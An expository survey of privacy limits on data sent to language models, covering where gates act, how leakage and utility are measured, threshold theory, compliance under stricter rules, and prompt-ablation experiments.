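# Privacy limits on data sent to language models: their effect on task success and on compliance

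## What is restricted, where, and how the effects are measured

The strongest large language models run on computers owned by companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and whatever a user types goes to those computers. Requests for help with a letter, a symptom or a debt often include personal details. Developers have therefore built many kinds of restriction on which details may reach a model and which a system built around a model may pass on to others.

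Anyone who sets such a restriction needs to know how much tightening it lowers the quality of the answers and the share of tasks the system completes. They also need to know whether a stricter limit makes the system more cautious and therefore better at obeying that limit. Utility usually means how good the result is for the user, and compliance is the share of cases in which the system stays within its rule. A gate is the component that enforces the rule by passing, changing or withholding each detail. It may be a list of patterns, a trained classifier or another language model. The less a gate's rule lets out, the stricter the gate is.

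### One request, three details

A patient whose health insurer has refused to pay for a treatment might ask a remote model to draft an appeal, and the request might include a diagnosis, a salary and a home address. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses an insurance appeal to illustrate how a routine task exposes medical and financial facts.

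The model needs the diagnosis because the appeal has to argue that the treatment suits the condition. The salary is irrelevant to an appeal on medical grounds, though it would matter if the patient were pleading hardship. The address belongs on the finished letter, but the patient can add it after the model has written the rest. The most sensitive of the three details is therefore the one the task requires. A filter that strips all health data would ruin this letter, and one that looks only for names and addresses would let the salary through. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) makes the same point with a peanut allergy, which matters to a request for hiking snacks but not to a request for a script that renames files.

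This approach draws on contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its setting. A flow has five parts: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves (the "transmission principle"). In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023) give the example of a healthcare provider that violates the norms by giving a patient's medical history to an insurance company for marketing. The patient can send the same history to the same company to support a claim without violating them. Huang and colleagues apply the theory to requests to a remote model. The user is the sender, the model is the recipient, and the transmission principle is necessity, so a detail should go out only if the model needs it for the task.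 They concede that dividing details into needed and unneeded oversimplifies norms that come in degrees. A patient may reasonably prefer a weaker letter to disclosing a diagnosis, but a gate that checks only necessity cannot account for that preference.

### Who receives the data, and where a limit can act

The model's operator is the obvious recipient of the data. *Guarding Your Conversations* (Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues, 2025) adds the operator's employees and contractors, hackers, and government agencies or other parties with a legal order. When a language model acts as an agent, meaning that it plans steps, calls software tools and sends messages on the user's behalf, the tools' providers and the messages' recipients also receive data. *Air Gap* (Bagdasaryan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) treats the message recipient as the party to guard against, such as an outside service that takes a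 restaurant booking and also asks about the customer's relationship status.

A limit can act at four points. The first is before the prompt leaves the user's device, where a gate can sanitize the text by deleting a detail, replacing it or making it vaguer. The second is in the prompt itself, through an instruction to the model. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma, 2026) tests such instructions, for instance that the model may mention a person's country but not their state or city. An instruction cannot protect the person whose details are in the prompt from the model's operator, who has already received the full text. It can only limit what the answer reveals to its readers.

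The third point is each tool call or message. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveys the controls available there, including checks on every action before it takes effect and labels that stay attached to a piece of data and block it from inappropriate destinations. The last point is memory. Many assistants store facts about a user and retrieve them later, so a salary that the assistant noted during the appeal could turn up months afterwards in a letter to a landlord. A limit can act when the assistant stores the fact or when it retrieves it.

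These points matter because an agent can copy the same data to several places as it works. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) describes a reimbursement assistant that extracts the text of an invoice, looks up company policy, keeps a running plan in memory and finally calls an expense tool. The invoice number and account reference can end up in the search query, the stored plan and the tool's log before the last step, which is the only one that needs them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) identifies seven such channels and measures three of them in teams of agents built on five models from 2024. Messages between agents leaked private fields in 68.8% of runs, and final outputs did so in 27.2%. In 41.7% of runs, data leaked only inside the system, where an audit of the final output would have missed it. The paper uses a strict standard that counts a field as leaked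 when one agent passes it unnecessarily to another agent of the same organisation. Many users would mind that less than a leak to a stranger.

For chat requests, the most common arrangement puts a small model on the user's own machine in front of the strong remote one. Siyan, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) named this set-up privacy-conscious delegation in *PAPILLON*. In their system, the local model first writes a new prompt that reveals as little as possible. After the remote model answers that prompt, the local model combines the answer with the original request, which never leaves the machine. In the insurance case, the remote model would receive the diagnosis and the reason for the refusal, and the local model would add the name and address to the draft that comes back. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) lists the main variants. Some systems keep long documents local and use the remote model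 only to break the task into parts. Others rewrite the request, substitute placeholders that show the type of the missing value, or add random noise to the sensitive words.

Users could avoid the problem by staying with the local model, but they would get worse answers. On multiple-choice medical questions, Huang and colleagues found that a local model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 34.0% correctly by itself and one with 8 billion answered 60.7%, against 79.5% for the remote GPT-4o with the full text. Any gate should at least match the local score, because if a sanitized request brings back something worse than the local model could have written alone, the user has given up some privacy without any benefit. The arrangement is also awkward because the weaker model has to judge, before any answer exists, what the stronger one will need.

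### Four outcomes of a gate's decision

For each detail in a request, the task either needs it or does not, and the gate either passes it or withholds it.

| | Gate passes the detail | Gate withholds the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Task needs it (the diagnosis) | The model can do the work | Over-withholding: the letter loses its argument |
| Task does not need it (the salary) | Leakage | The gate protects the user at no cost |

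Leakage here means disclosing anything on a fixed list of private details. A rule violation is a breach of whatever rule is in force, so what counts as a violation changes when the rule tightens.

A study that reports only leakage covers one cell of the table. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that an agent that returns nothing leaks nothing. Even a useless gate can have a high share of correct decisions. In the median AgentLeak scenario, the agent holds 29 sensitive fields and the task needs about 3 of them. A gate that withheld all 29 would decide correctly on 26, roughly 90%, but the task would fail. Huang and colleagues deliberately produced a milder version of this failure. They trained a small model to rewrite requests, with a penalty for leaks and a credit for each needed detail that survived. When they dropped the credit, the share of general requests with a leak fell from 8.0% to 3.3%,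 but the share of needed details that survived in medical requests also fell, from 71.0% to 29.9%. When they dropped the penalty instead, survival in medical requests rose to 83.0%, but almost half of the general requests leaked.

Task success alone is just as misleading. A system that forwards everything will score well, and many tasks are too easy for a missing detail to affect the result. On the general requests in the same benchmark, a local model with 7 billion parameters, working alone, matched or beat the unprotected remote answer 89.9% of the time. A gate that blocked all of these requests from reaching the remote model would therefore have lowered the success rate by about ten points.

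A study of utility therefore has to vary strictness and report both task success and what the gate withheld. A study of compliance also has to count over-withholding and abstention (refusals to send or answer a request). Without those counts, a fall in rule violations after a limit tightens could mean that the system became more careful about the details the rule forbids, that it began to hold back everything, or that it stopped answering. Some studies do check for abstention. Ma and colleagues report that their agent produced a usable action in every test case, so none of the methods they compared gained privacy through refusal.

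### How studies score leakage and quality

The simplest test of leakage searches the output for the private value. Mireshghallah and colleagues did this with meeting summaries. For another task, they also gave the answer alone to a separate model, which had to name the person behind a secret. This second test was sensible because a plain search misses paraphrase. The search finds nothing if a profile mentions Brooklyn and the model writes "New York City", or if the model writes "the capital of France" for Paris. Disclosure by implication or at an intermediate level of detail is called semantic leakage, and Fujita and colleagues found that it made up 62% of the violations across eleven models. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared detection methods on 1,000 labelled text segments. A search for planted markers found 8% of the leaks, and adding patterns for things like card numbers raised that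 to 18%. A language model that judged the meaning found about 93%, but it also flagged some 5 to 6% of the clean segments.

Such judges are now standard, and they work well when the question is narrow. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), the judge had an explicit list of protected details and agreed with human annotators on 95.5% of them. The direction of judges' errors varies. In *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of office agents, the judge matched the human consensus in 88% of cases, and 38 of the 43 mismatches were uses of private information that it had missed. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), the judge matched a human reviewer on 93 of 100 conversations and tended to err by flagging partial disclosures. That benchmark counts a leak only when the core of a secret is revealed fully and explicitly, so replacing "San Francisco" with "California" would probably pass there but fail under Fujita and colleagues'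 country-level rule. Comparing leak rates across benchmarks therefore requires checking how each one defines a leak.

Judges do much worse on the broader question of whether someone who read only the sanitized text would still learn a given fact or confidently infer it. Ma and colleagues compared verdicts on this question with human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.09 and a count of shared words scored 0.25, while two human readers reached 0.74 with each other. The best of three further judges reached 0.49. Both automatic measures gave nearly the same results whatever the sanitizer did, but according to the human labels, the share of facts a reader could infer fell from 100% without protection to between 24% and 53% with it. Automatic measures can therefore distort a comparison of strict and lax settings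 in either direction. String matching exaggerates the benefit of a gate that paraphrases, and here the judge failed to detect a real benefit, though the sample was only 17 items per method.

Quality is harder to score than leakage. *PrivAct* (2026) cites the validation of PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark of agent actions, in which the judge's agreement with humans had a kappa of 0.82 for leakage but 0.56 for helpfulness. Judges that compare two answers also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the pair. Siyan and colleagues therefore ran each comparison in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties, which favours the privacy system. Human raters agreed with the result in 65% to 71% of cases.

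Some studies instead use a reward model, which is trained on human preferences and gives an answer a single score. Liu and colleagues subtract the score of the answer to the original prompt from the score of the answer to the sanitized one. This is quick and lets them test one detail at a time. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) documents that reward scores rise with length regardless of content, and *SteerRM* (2026) reports that politeness and formatting also affect them; with style held constant, many reward models pick the better answer only slightly more often than chance. If the remote model pads an appeal letter with general advice because the diagnosis is missing, the score may rise even though the letter is worse. Text similarity, which Uzor and colleagues computed between the answers with and without their filter, has a related flaw, since a letter about the wrong illness can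 closely resemble the right one.

Human raters are the reference for all of these methods, but they are slow and expensive, and the length of an answer also sways them. Their ratings cover only the questions they are given. Uzor and colleagues had 39 students and staff put health questions to their system and rate the results. The ratings were favourable, but the participants had invented the private details, so none of their own information was at risk, and they judged whether the model had understood the question, not whether an unfiltered answer would have been better.

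Tasks with a checkable result, such as answering an exam question with a known answer or booking an appointment on the correct date, give the most reliable measure of utility. An insurance appeal letter has no known correct answer, and its real test, the insurer's decision, comes long after the model has finished. Studies of such writing therefore have to rely on judges, reward models and raters.

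## What theory predicts when a limit is tightened

A gate usually has to pass or block a detail based on uncertain evidence that it is private, such as a classifier's confidence or a string of digits that looks like an account number. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study how people detect faint signals in noise, describes such decisions with a score and a threshold. The gate gives higher scores to details that look more private and blocks any detail that scores above a threshold t. Lowering t makes the gate stricter.

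### A gate as a threshold

Suppose the scores of harmless details are normally distributed with mean 0 and those of private details with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The distributions overlap, so every threshold produces some mistakes. In a batch of 200 private and 800 harmless details, lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 reduces the number of private details let through from about 62 to 13, but raises the number of harmless details blocked from about 53 to 247. The table also shows how often a task succeeds if it needs one or three harmless details and fails when any of them is missing.

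| Threshold t | Private details that leak (of 200) | Harmless details the gate blocks (of 800) | Success if the task needs one | Success if the task needs three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 138 | 5 | 99% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 62 | 53 | 93% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 247 | 69% | 33% |
| −0.5 | 1 | 553 | 31% | 3% |

A stricter threshold reduces leakage because the gate blocks more of everything, but the number of harmless details blocked per leak prevented rises with each step. Moving t from 2.5 to 1.5 blocks fewer than one extra harmless detail per leak prevented. The next step blocks four, and the step after that about 25. Two experiments that each tighten a gate by one step can therefore both be correct even if one shows almost no loss of utility and the other shows a collapse, because the first may have started with a lax gate and the second with a strict one.

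The success rates assume that the gate errs on each detail independently. If it passed or blocked all three together, as a filter for health terms might, success at t = 0.5 would be 69%, the same as for a single detail. The example also assumes that the task needs only harmless details. The diagnosis in the insurance appeal would probably score like a private detail, and private details get through 31% of the time at t = 1.5 and 7% at t = 0.5.

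Signal detection theory separates two properties of the gate. As Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, define them, sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread, and the criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. Researchers can estimate both from the share H of private details that the gate blocks and the share F of harmless details that it blocks:

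d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)),

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In the example d′ is 2 at every threshold, and c falls from 0.5 to −0.5 as t goes from 1.5 to 0.5. A better gate would have a larger d′. If private details scored around 3 instead of 2, a threshold of 1.5 would leak 13 of them and still block only 53 harmless ones. That is the same leakage as the strict gate achieves, without its losses, and a study that counts only leaks cannot tell the two gates apart.

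The closest evidence, which concerns refusals of harmful requests, suggests that a stricter instruction moves a language model's threshold for refusing more than it improves the model's ability to tell the cases apart. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's text). The average criterion, which measures the threshold, fell from 0.506 under vague prompts to 0.435 under explicit ones, and to 0.363 when the prompt also set a default for doubtful cases, such as refusing if unsure. Sensitivity, which measures the ability to tell the cases apart, hardly changed, at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. For a model with those averages, going from the first kind of prompt to the third would raise refusals of unsafe requests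 from about 75% to 80% and refusals of safe ones from about 5% to 6%. The result rests mainly on ten open-weight models, because the three strongest models received only 28 to 30 requests each.

Dong and colleagues moved the criterion deliberately. They asked open models whether a tool would help in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. Adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations made it more likely to act but did not significantly change its sensitivity. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity and also shifted the criterion. A developer who tightens a rule and retrains the model at the same time may therefore get a gate that is both more cautious and better at telling cases apart. The results also cast some doubt on the smooth curves in the example, because the models responded to whether the evidence favoured acting but hardly at all to how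 strongly it did. If privacy gates behave the same way, several small changes in strictness may have no effect before another has a large one.

Theory gives a firmer answer about utility for an ideal gate, which always makes the most useful disclosure its limit allows, than for the fallible gate in the threshold model. Xu and Zhao (2025), in *Privacy-Constrained Signals*, represent a limit as the set of things an observer may learn about a sensitive fact, and assume that a limit which permits a disclosure also permits any less informative one. A stricter limit is then a smaller set. Everything it allows was already allowed under the looser limit, so the best achievable result can stay the same or get worse, but it cannot improve. The framework covers differential privacy, a family of numerical limits on how much an output can reveal about a person. A differentially private mechanism meets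 its limit by construction, whereas a language model given a written rule may break it.

### A standard that moves with the rule

The claim that a system complies better with a stricter limit is much stronger than the claim that a stricter limit reduces leakage. The list that defines leakage stays the same when the limit is tightened, but some outputs that were acceptable become violations even if the system behaves as before.

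Let t again stand for the limit, this time as a ceiling on a scale of detail where 0 means no mention of a place, 1 the continent, 2 the country, 3 the state and 4 the city. A smaller t is still stricter. Let D(t) be the finest level that an output discloses under ceiling t. The violation rate is the probability that the output is finer than the ceiling:

V(t) = P(D(t) > t).

This is in essence the definition that Fujita and colleagues use.

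Suppose that 5% of outputs name the city and 25% name the state under a state-level ceiling. The operator then lowers the ceiling to the country level. The table gives three ways the system might respond.

| | Names the city | Names the state | Country or coarser | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ceiling | 5% | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Country ceiling, behaviour unchanged | 5% | 25% | 70% | 30% |
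| Country ceiling, more careful | 2% | 13% | 85% | 15% |
| Country ceiling, very cautious | 1% | 2% | 97% | 3% |

The "more careful" system names the city less than half as often as before and the state about half as often. It protects the user better by any fixed standard, but it breaks its own, tighter rule three times as often. Only the very cautious system shows the paradoxical result of complying better with a tighter limit.

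For a move from ceiling t to a stricter ceiling s, the change in the violation rate is

V(s) − V(t) = P(s < D(t) ≤ t) − (P(D(t) > s) − P(D(s) > s)).

The first term is the share of outputs that only the new rule forbids, here 25%. The bracket is the drop in the share of outputs finer than the new ceiling. Compliance improves only if that drop exceeds the newly forbidden share. In the example, the share finer than the ceiling must fall by more than 25 of its 30 percentage points, so more than five in every six offending outputs have to disappear. The paradox is easiest to produce when the system rarely used the permission it lost. If only 1% of outputs had named the state, a drop of slightly more than one point would be enough.

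When a speed limit is lowered, drivers may slow down but still exceed the new limit. *20mph Research Study* (Maher, with Atkins and AECOM, 2018), an evaluation for the British government, examined English streets where the limit fell from 30 to 20 mph without speed bumps or other physical changes. The median speed in residential areas fell by only 0.7 mph, and 47% of drivers there kept to the new limit. Speeds fell more in Wales, which made 20 mph the default in built-up areas. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Wales’ first full year of 20 mph default limits*, the mean speed fell from 28.7 mph, which was 1.3 mph below the old limit, to 24.9 mph, which was 4.9 mph above the new one.

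### What could shift behaviour further than the rule

A flat ban may be easier to apply than a conditional permission. Fujita and colleagues' country-level rule lets a model mention the country only if the task requires it. To follow that rule, the model has to judge what the task requires and how precise each phrase is, including phrases like "Bay Area". A ban on mentioning any location removes the judgment about need. *TRAP* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that handle private documents, uses an automatic procedure to rewrite system prompts, with instructions to favour plain commands and avoid exceptions such as "unless explicitly required". That design choice is not evidence that plain commands work better. Fujita and colleagues measured more violations under bans than under partial ceilings for some types of attribute, and fewer for others.

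A strict rule may also change the default for doubtful cases. Under a loose rule, a gate that cannot classify "Bay Area" as a state-level or city-level description might pass it. Under a rule to withhold doubtful details, the gate may omit the location, which drops the output from level 3 or 4 to level 0 when the new ceiling required only a drop to level 2. The paradox requires such overshooting. Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar shift in refusals: 12 of their 13 models refused more readily under prompts that set a default for doubtful cases than under vague prompts. Withholding doubtful details also reduces task success, as the threshold model predicts, because some of those details are harmless and needed for the task.

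The system may also send fewer messages. If each message has a 2% chance of breaking the rule, an agent that sends 20 messages during a task has a 33% chance of at least one violation, and an agent that sends five has a 10% chance. Compliance per task improves a great deal, even though each message is just as likely to break the rule. This is a real gain only if the agent can do the task properly with five messages.

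Other mechanisms lower compliance. The most obvious is that a tighter rule is more likely to forbid what the task calls for. A model can introduce a person without breaking a rule that allows country-level detail, but the same request conflicts with a complete ban on personal background. Under the same full ban on occupational information, Fujita and colleagues recorded violations in 0.2% of outputs that recommended productivity habits and 68.7% of outputs that described the person's professional background. A model could point out the conflict and omit the fact, but most of the outputs in such cases disclosed it without comment.

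A full ban can also be broken in more ways than a partial limit. Under a state-level ceiling, only an output that identifies the city is a violation. Under a full ban, an output that identifies the state, country or continent is also a violation, as is any hint that lets a reader infer one of them. In one of Fujita and colleagues' examples, the model had to conceal that a person taught special education. It left out the job title but wrote that the person designed "individualized education programs", which still identifies the job. A model may break a ban this way because it treats the rule as covering only the obvious words.

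*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on some models, more forceful instructions to protect a value made that value easier to infer.

In work on regulation, the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argued that an agency without the resources to enforce a standard fully should usually choose a less stringent one. Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, showed that this advice depends on how the penalty is set. Viscusi and Zeckhauser assumed a fixed fine, whatever the size of the breach. A tougher standard then raises the cost of complying but not the cost of breaching, so some firms stop complying. If the fine grows with the size of the breach, a tougher standard also raises the cost of breaching. Developers who train language models on privacy rules similarly choose penalties.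 If they penalise naming the city no more than naming the country, training does not push a model that will break the rule anyway towards the less specific answer.

### Abstention and the choice of denominator

When a system declines tasks, the paradox can seem to occur even if the system handles private details the same way as before. For example, suppose a system given 100 tasks under a loose rule completes all of them and breaks the rule in 10. Under a strict rule, it declines 50, completes the other 50 and breaks the rule in 8. The total number of violations falls, but the violation rate among completed tasks rises from 10% to 16%.

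| | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 100 | 50 |
| Completed tasks with a violation | 10 | 8 |
| Violation rate over all tasks | 10% | 8% |
| Violation rate over completed tasks | 10% | 16% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 90 | 42 |

Compliance rose across all tasks, but violations became more common among completed tasks. Both rates are correct. An operator who wants to know how many incidents to expect from a given number of users needs the rate over all tasks, while a user who has just received an answer and wonders whether getting it disclosed private data needs the rate over completed tasks.

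Some benchmarks report the second kind of figure for leakage. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses an adjusted leakage rate, which counts only responses that score at least 2 on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 3. This prevents useless answers from improving the result, but it introduces a selection effect. Suppose a system completes 100 tasks under a loose rule and commits 10 violations, 9 of them on 20 risky tasks. If a strict rule makes it decline those 20 but doesn't change how it handles the other 80, its violation rate falls from 10% to 1.25%, although it is no more careful on any task it completes. Comparing only the 80 tasks completed under both rules avoids this effect, since the violation rate on those tasks is 1.25% both times.

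A system that answers but withholds too much can distort the count in the same way as one that declines. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) therefore reports three shares: responses that leak, responses that omit relevant information, and "clean" responses that do neither. With a prompt that stressed privacy, the best model, GPT-5.5, leaked in 14.5% of responses and was clean in 70.7%. The remaining 14.8% leaked nothing but left out something the task needed, so measuring leakage alone would have missed about half of the failures. When a stricter rule reduces violations, a rise in the clean share means the system has become better at following the rule, while a fall means it has probably just moved its threshold for withholding information.

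### The TRAP theorem

Moon and colleagues argue that a model restrained only by instructions or training cannot combine task success with perfect privacy. In their benchmark, an agent receives a document with private fields, such as a passport number. One request requires the agent to enter a private field into a software tool, and another asks for the field's value. Of the 22 models they tested, every one that completed more than 60% of the tasks withheld the value less than 27% of the time. Better prompts raised one score but lowered the other, and Moon and colleagues set out to prove that this tradeoff was inevitable.

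The proof considers a private text followed by an attack of length N. It assumes that at every position in the attack there is a chance greater than some fixed ε > 0 of an event that triggers leakage, and that a model which succeeds at the task must have such a trigger. The chance of passing one position without a trigger is then at most 1 − ε, and the chance of passing all N is at most (1 − ε)^N. It follows that

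P(leak) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)^N ≥ 1 − e^(−εN),

which approaches certainty as the attack gets longer. On this argument, instructions and training can make ε smaller but never zero.

The support for ε > 0 comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores for possible next tokens (words or parts of words) into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so every token gets a probability above zero. But the proof needs one fixed ε that holds at every position, and probabilities that are all positive can still shrink toward zero from one position to the next. If the chance of a leak at position n were 0.001/n², the total risk would stay below 0.17% however long the attack went on. A defender of the theorem could reply that the raw scores in real models are bounded, which keeps every probability above a fixed minimum, but that minimum may be extremely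 low.

The theorem requires only that ε be above zero, so the success rate it guarantees can be high or negligible. With ε = 0.001, an attack with 1,000 positions succeeds at least 63% of the time. With ε at one in a billion, the guarantee falls to one success in a million such attacks. Even a model that has never seen a person's nine-digit passport number has about a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it at random. An instruction that cut the risk per attack from one in ten to one in ten thousand would be a great practical improvement and still be consistent with the theorem. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a stricter rule will fail to improve compliance.

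Small probabilities matter to a large service. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the risk of at least one bad output in n requests as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability of a bad output on request i. If the probability of a leak is one in a million per request, a single user will probably never see one, but a service that answers a billion requests should expect about a thousand. These probabilities can be estimated, and an estimate is far more useful for judging a privacy rule than a proof that the risk is not zero. Using 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

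The theorem also doesn't explain the results that prompted it. Where a model allowed it, Moon and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so never produces one with a tiny probability. The leaks they saw with this method therefore came from models for which disclosure was the most likely response. For two models, Fujita and colleagues found nearly the same violation rates with greedy decoding as with random sampling, which also suggests that improbable tokens contribute little.

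The proof also does not show that privacy conflicts with usefulness. Its lower bound follows from the assumption about ε alone, not the assumption about task success, so it applies even to a model that fails every task. Moon and colleagues point out that a model that refuses everything gets a perfect privacy score, but that model also uses softmax, so by their argument a long enough attack would break it. The trade-off in their data may well be real, but the threshold model explains it more simply. An instruction that makes a model less likely to repeat a passport number can also make it less likely to enter the number into a form.

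The theorem does not cover details that the model never receives. Moon and colleagues accept this and recommend replacing private values with labelled placeholders, which the tool converts back after the model has finished. They describe this as a guarantee of zero leakage. A softmax model could still print the right number by chance, but its output would reveal no more about the number than the rest of the document does. When the private fields were labelled correctly, this method brought the privacy score to at least 90% on every model they tested while preserving task accuracy. It suits values that the model only has to copy, such as a passport number or a bank account. It would not help with the diagnosis in the insurance appeal, because the model has to read it.

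## Experiments that remove or replace details in a prompt

The most direct way to find out what a private detail contributes is to send a model the same request with and without it and compare the answers. Researchers usually set the model to choose its most probable words, so that chance variation does not hide the effect. Any difference should then come from the edit, but not necessarily from the missing fact alone, because cutting a clause often means rewording the rest of the sentence, and the new wording may also affect the answer.

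### Removing one detail at a time

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. They selected 384 prompts with exactly five sensitive statements each, so that differences between prompts could not come from one disclosing more than another. Some prompts were real requests from public chat logs, and others were requests into which a model had inserted an invented personal profile. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the prompts into six kinds of task and the statements into seven kinds of information. It then deleted one statement at a time and answered the prompt with and without that statement, and a reward model scored the answers. A negative change in score means the answer got worse without the statement.

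| Task | Information removed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Task execution (delegated actions, coding, formatting) | Social | −14.25 |
| Task execution | Health | +0.19 |
| Personal conversation and support | Health | −5.78 |
| Personal conversation and support | Social | −2.07 |
| Analysis and reasoning | Health | +0.12 |
| Requests for information | Financial | +0.56 |

The large losses are easy to understand, since an assistant cannot plan a family dinner without knowing who is in the family and can hardly comfort someone about an illness it has not heard of. Liu and colleagues take the gains as evidence that irrelevant details distract the model, but the gains are small. Developers usually train reward models so that a difference of d between two scores corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)) that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. If these scores work that way,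 a person would prefer the shorter prompt's answer with a probability of 55% for a gain of 0.19 and 64% for a gain of 0.56, but would almost certainly prefer the longer prompt's answer for a loss of 5.78.

The averages also rest on few cases. The 384 prompts contain 1,920 statements, which fall into 42 combinations of task and information. If the mix resembles that of the full collection of 9,757 prompts, the average of −14.25 comes from about 20 statements, +0.19 from about 10 and +0.56 from about 9. A single answer that improved by five points could have produced the +0.56. Liu and colleagues report no margins of error and used only one reward model, whose scores may also depend on length and style. For the two gains, it is safer to conclude that removal did no measurable harm than that it helped.

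### A gap or a false value

A gate can also replace a detail with a realistic false one instead of deleting it. Liu and colleagues tested this too, and told the editing model to avoid anything that looked like a placeholder. For health information in task execution, deletion scored 14.04 points better than replacement. Deletion had raised the score by 0.19 points, so replacement must have lowered it by about 13.85. They attribute this to the model treating the false illness as a fact and planning around it, whereas a model that reads of no illness gives a general answer. In the insurance appeal, a false diagnosis would produce a letter that argues for the wrong treatment, while a missing one would leave a gap that the patient could see and fill.

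The two health results are hard to reconcile. If health information is mostly noise in these tasks, replacing one illness with another should also matter little. Perhaps the reward model received the original prompt and gave lower scores to answers that mentioned the wrong illness, but Liu and colleagues do not specify which version it received. If that is the reason, a local program could recover part of the loss by putting the true illness back into the answer.

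Replacing details worked slightly better than deleting them when users wanted sympathy or a method. The advantage was 1.64 points for health details in personal conversation and 1.33 points for financial details in problem solving. For example, an invented debt lets the model demonstrate a calculation that the user can repeat with the real figures.

Replacing details harms the results less when a program chooses the substitutes to suit the task. In *Anti-adversarial Learning*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a system that replaces names and rare words with the alternatives that a small local model predicts will change the result least. They tested it on 400 invented counselling dialogues and measured how often an attacker could infer the client's occupation.

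| Version of the text | Correct answers | Quality score | Attacker infers occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.9% | 3.86 | 60.3% |
| Ordinary redaction | 96.9% | 3.56 | 55.0% |
| Replacement, ratio 0.1 | 96.0% | 3.63 | 45.8% |
| Replacement, ratio 0.2 | 93.0% | 3.61 | 37.8% |
| Replacement, ratio 0.3 | 90.5% | 3.46 | 17.3% |

At each step, replacing more words protected the client better but made the answers worse. The trade-off was uneven. The last step lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and the attacker's success by 20 points, while the step before it lowered accuracy by 3 points and the attacker's success by 8. Ordinary redaction left accuracy unchanged but lowered the quality score, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the loss of quality.

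### Removing two details together

Two details may matter more, or less, together than separately. Liu and colleagues therefore removed every pair of statements and computed an interaction score,

I(A,B) = ΔR(A,B) − (ΔR(A) + ΔR(B)),

where ΔR is the change in the reward score. They interpret a negative score as a sign that two details support each other and a positive one as a sign that they overlap. The formula implies roughly the opposite. Suppose the answer loses 10 points when the model lacks some piece of information:

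| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B duplicate each other | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| The model needs both A and B | −10 | −10 | −10 | +10 |

If a prompt mentions that someone is a student and that they spend their evenings studying, deleting just one of these statements does no harm, because the other still conveys the point. Harm occurs only when both are deleted, which gives the pair a negative score. Details that work only in combination get a positive score, because deleting one does as much harm as deleting both.

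The most extreme interaction score was +47.8, for social information and interests in task execution. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing unrelated noise sharpens the model's focus, but a positive interaction does not mean that the answer improved. The interaction score would also be +47.8 if removing both details left the task score unchanged and the two separate deletions lowered it by a total of 47.8 points. They report an average loss of 14.25 points for deleting social information. Even if deleting interests lowered the score by the same amount, removing both would have had to raise it by 19 points to produce this interaction, more than thirty times the largest gain they highlight for a single deletion.

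This figure is based on about 20 pairs, by the same estimate as before, and the next highest, +28.2 for health and professional background in personal support, on only about 5. A few unusual prompts probably account for much of both figures. It still makes sense to hide duplicate details together, since one reveals the other, but these scores are a poor way to find duplicates.

### A local model with two settings

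Liu and colleagues turned their findings into guidelines and trained a local model with 4 billion parameters to apply them. In its utility-first mode, the model keeps a detail when the answer depends on its exact value. In its privacy-first mode, the model deletes details by default and keeps one only when the request would make no sense without it. The researchers tested both modes on 200 prompts of their own and on a benchmark from the PAPILLON project.

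| Test set | Mode | Private statements still in the prompt | Answers at least as good as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own prompts | Utility first | 72.8% | 87.0% |
| Own prompts | Privacy first | 40.5% | 66.0% |
| PAPILLON benchmark | Utility first | 49.1% | 77.1% |
| PAPILLON benchmark | Privacy first | 14.8% | 58.1% |

On both sets, the stricter mode removed about another third of the private statements and lowered the share of good answers by about 20 percentage points. The best version of PAPILLON disclosed less, but on the first set only 24% of its answers matched the original. One reason for caution is that the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, taught the local model and judged the results.

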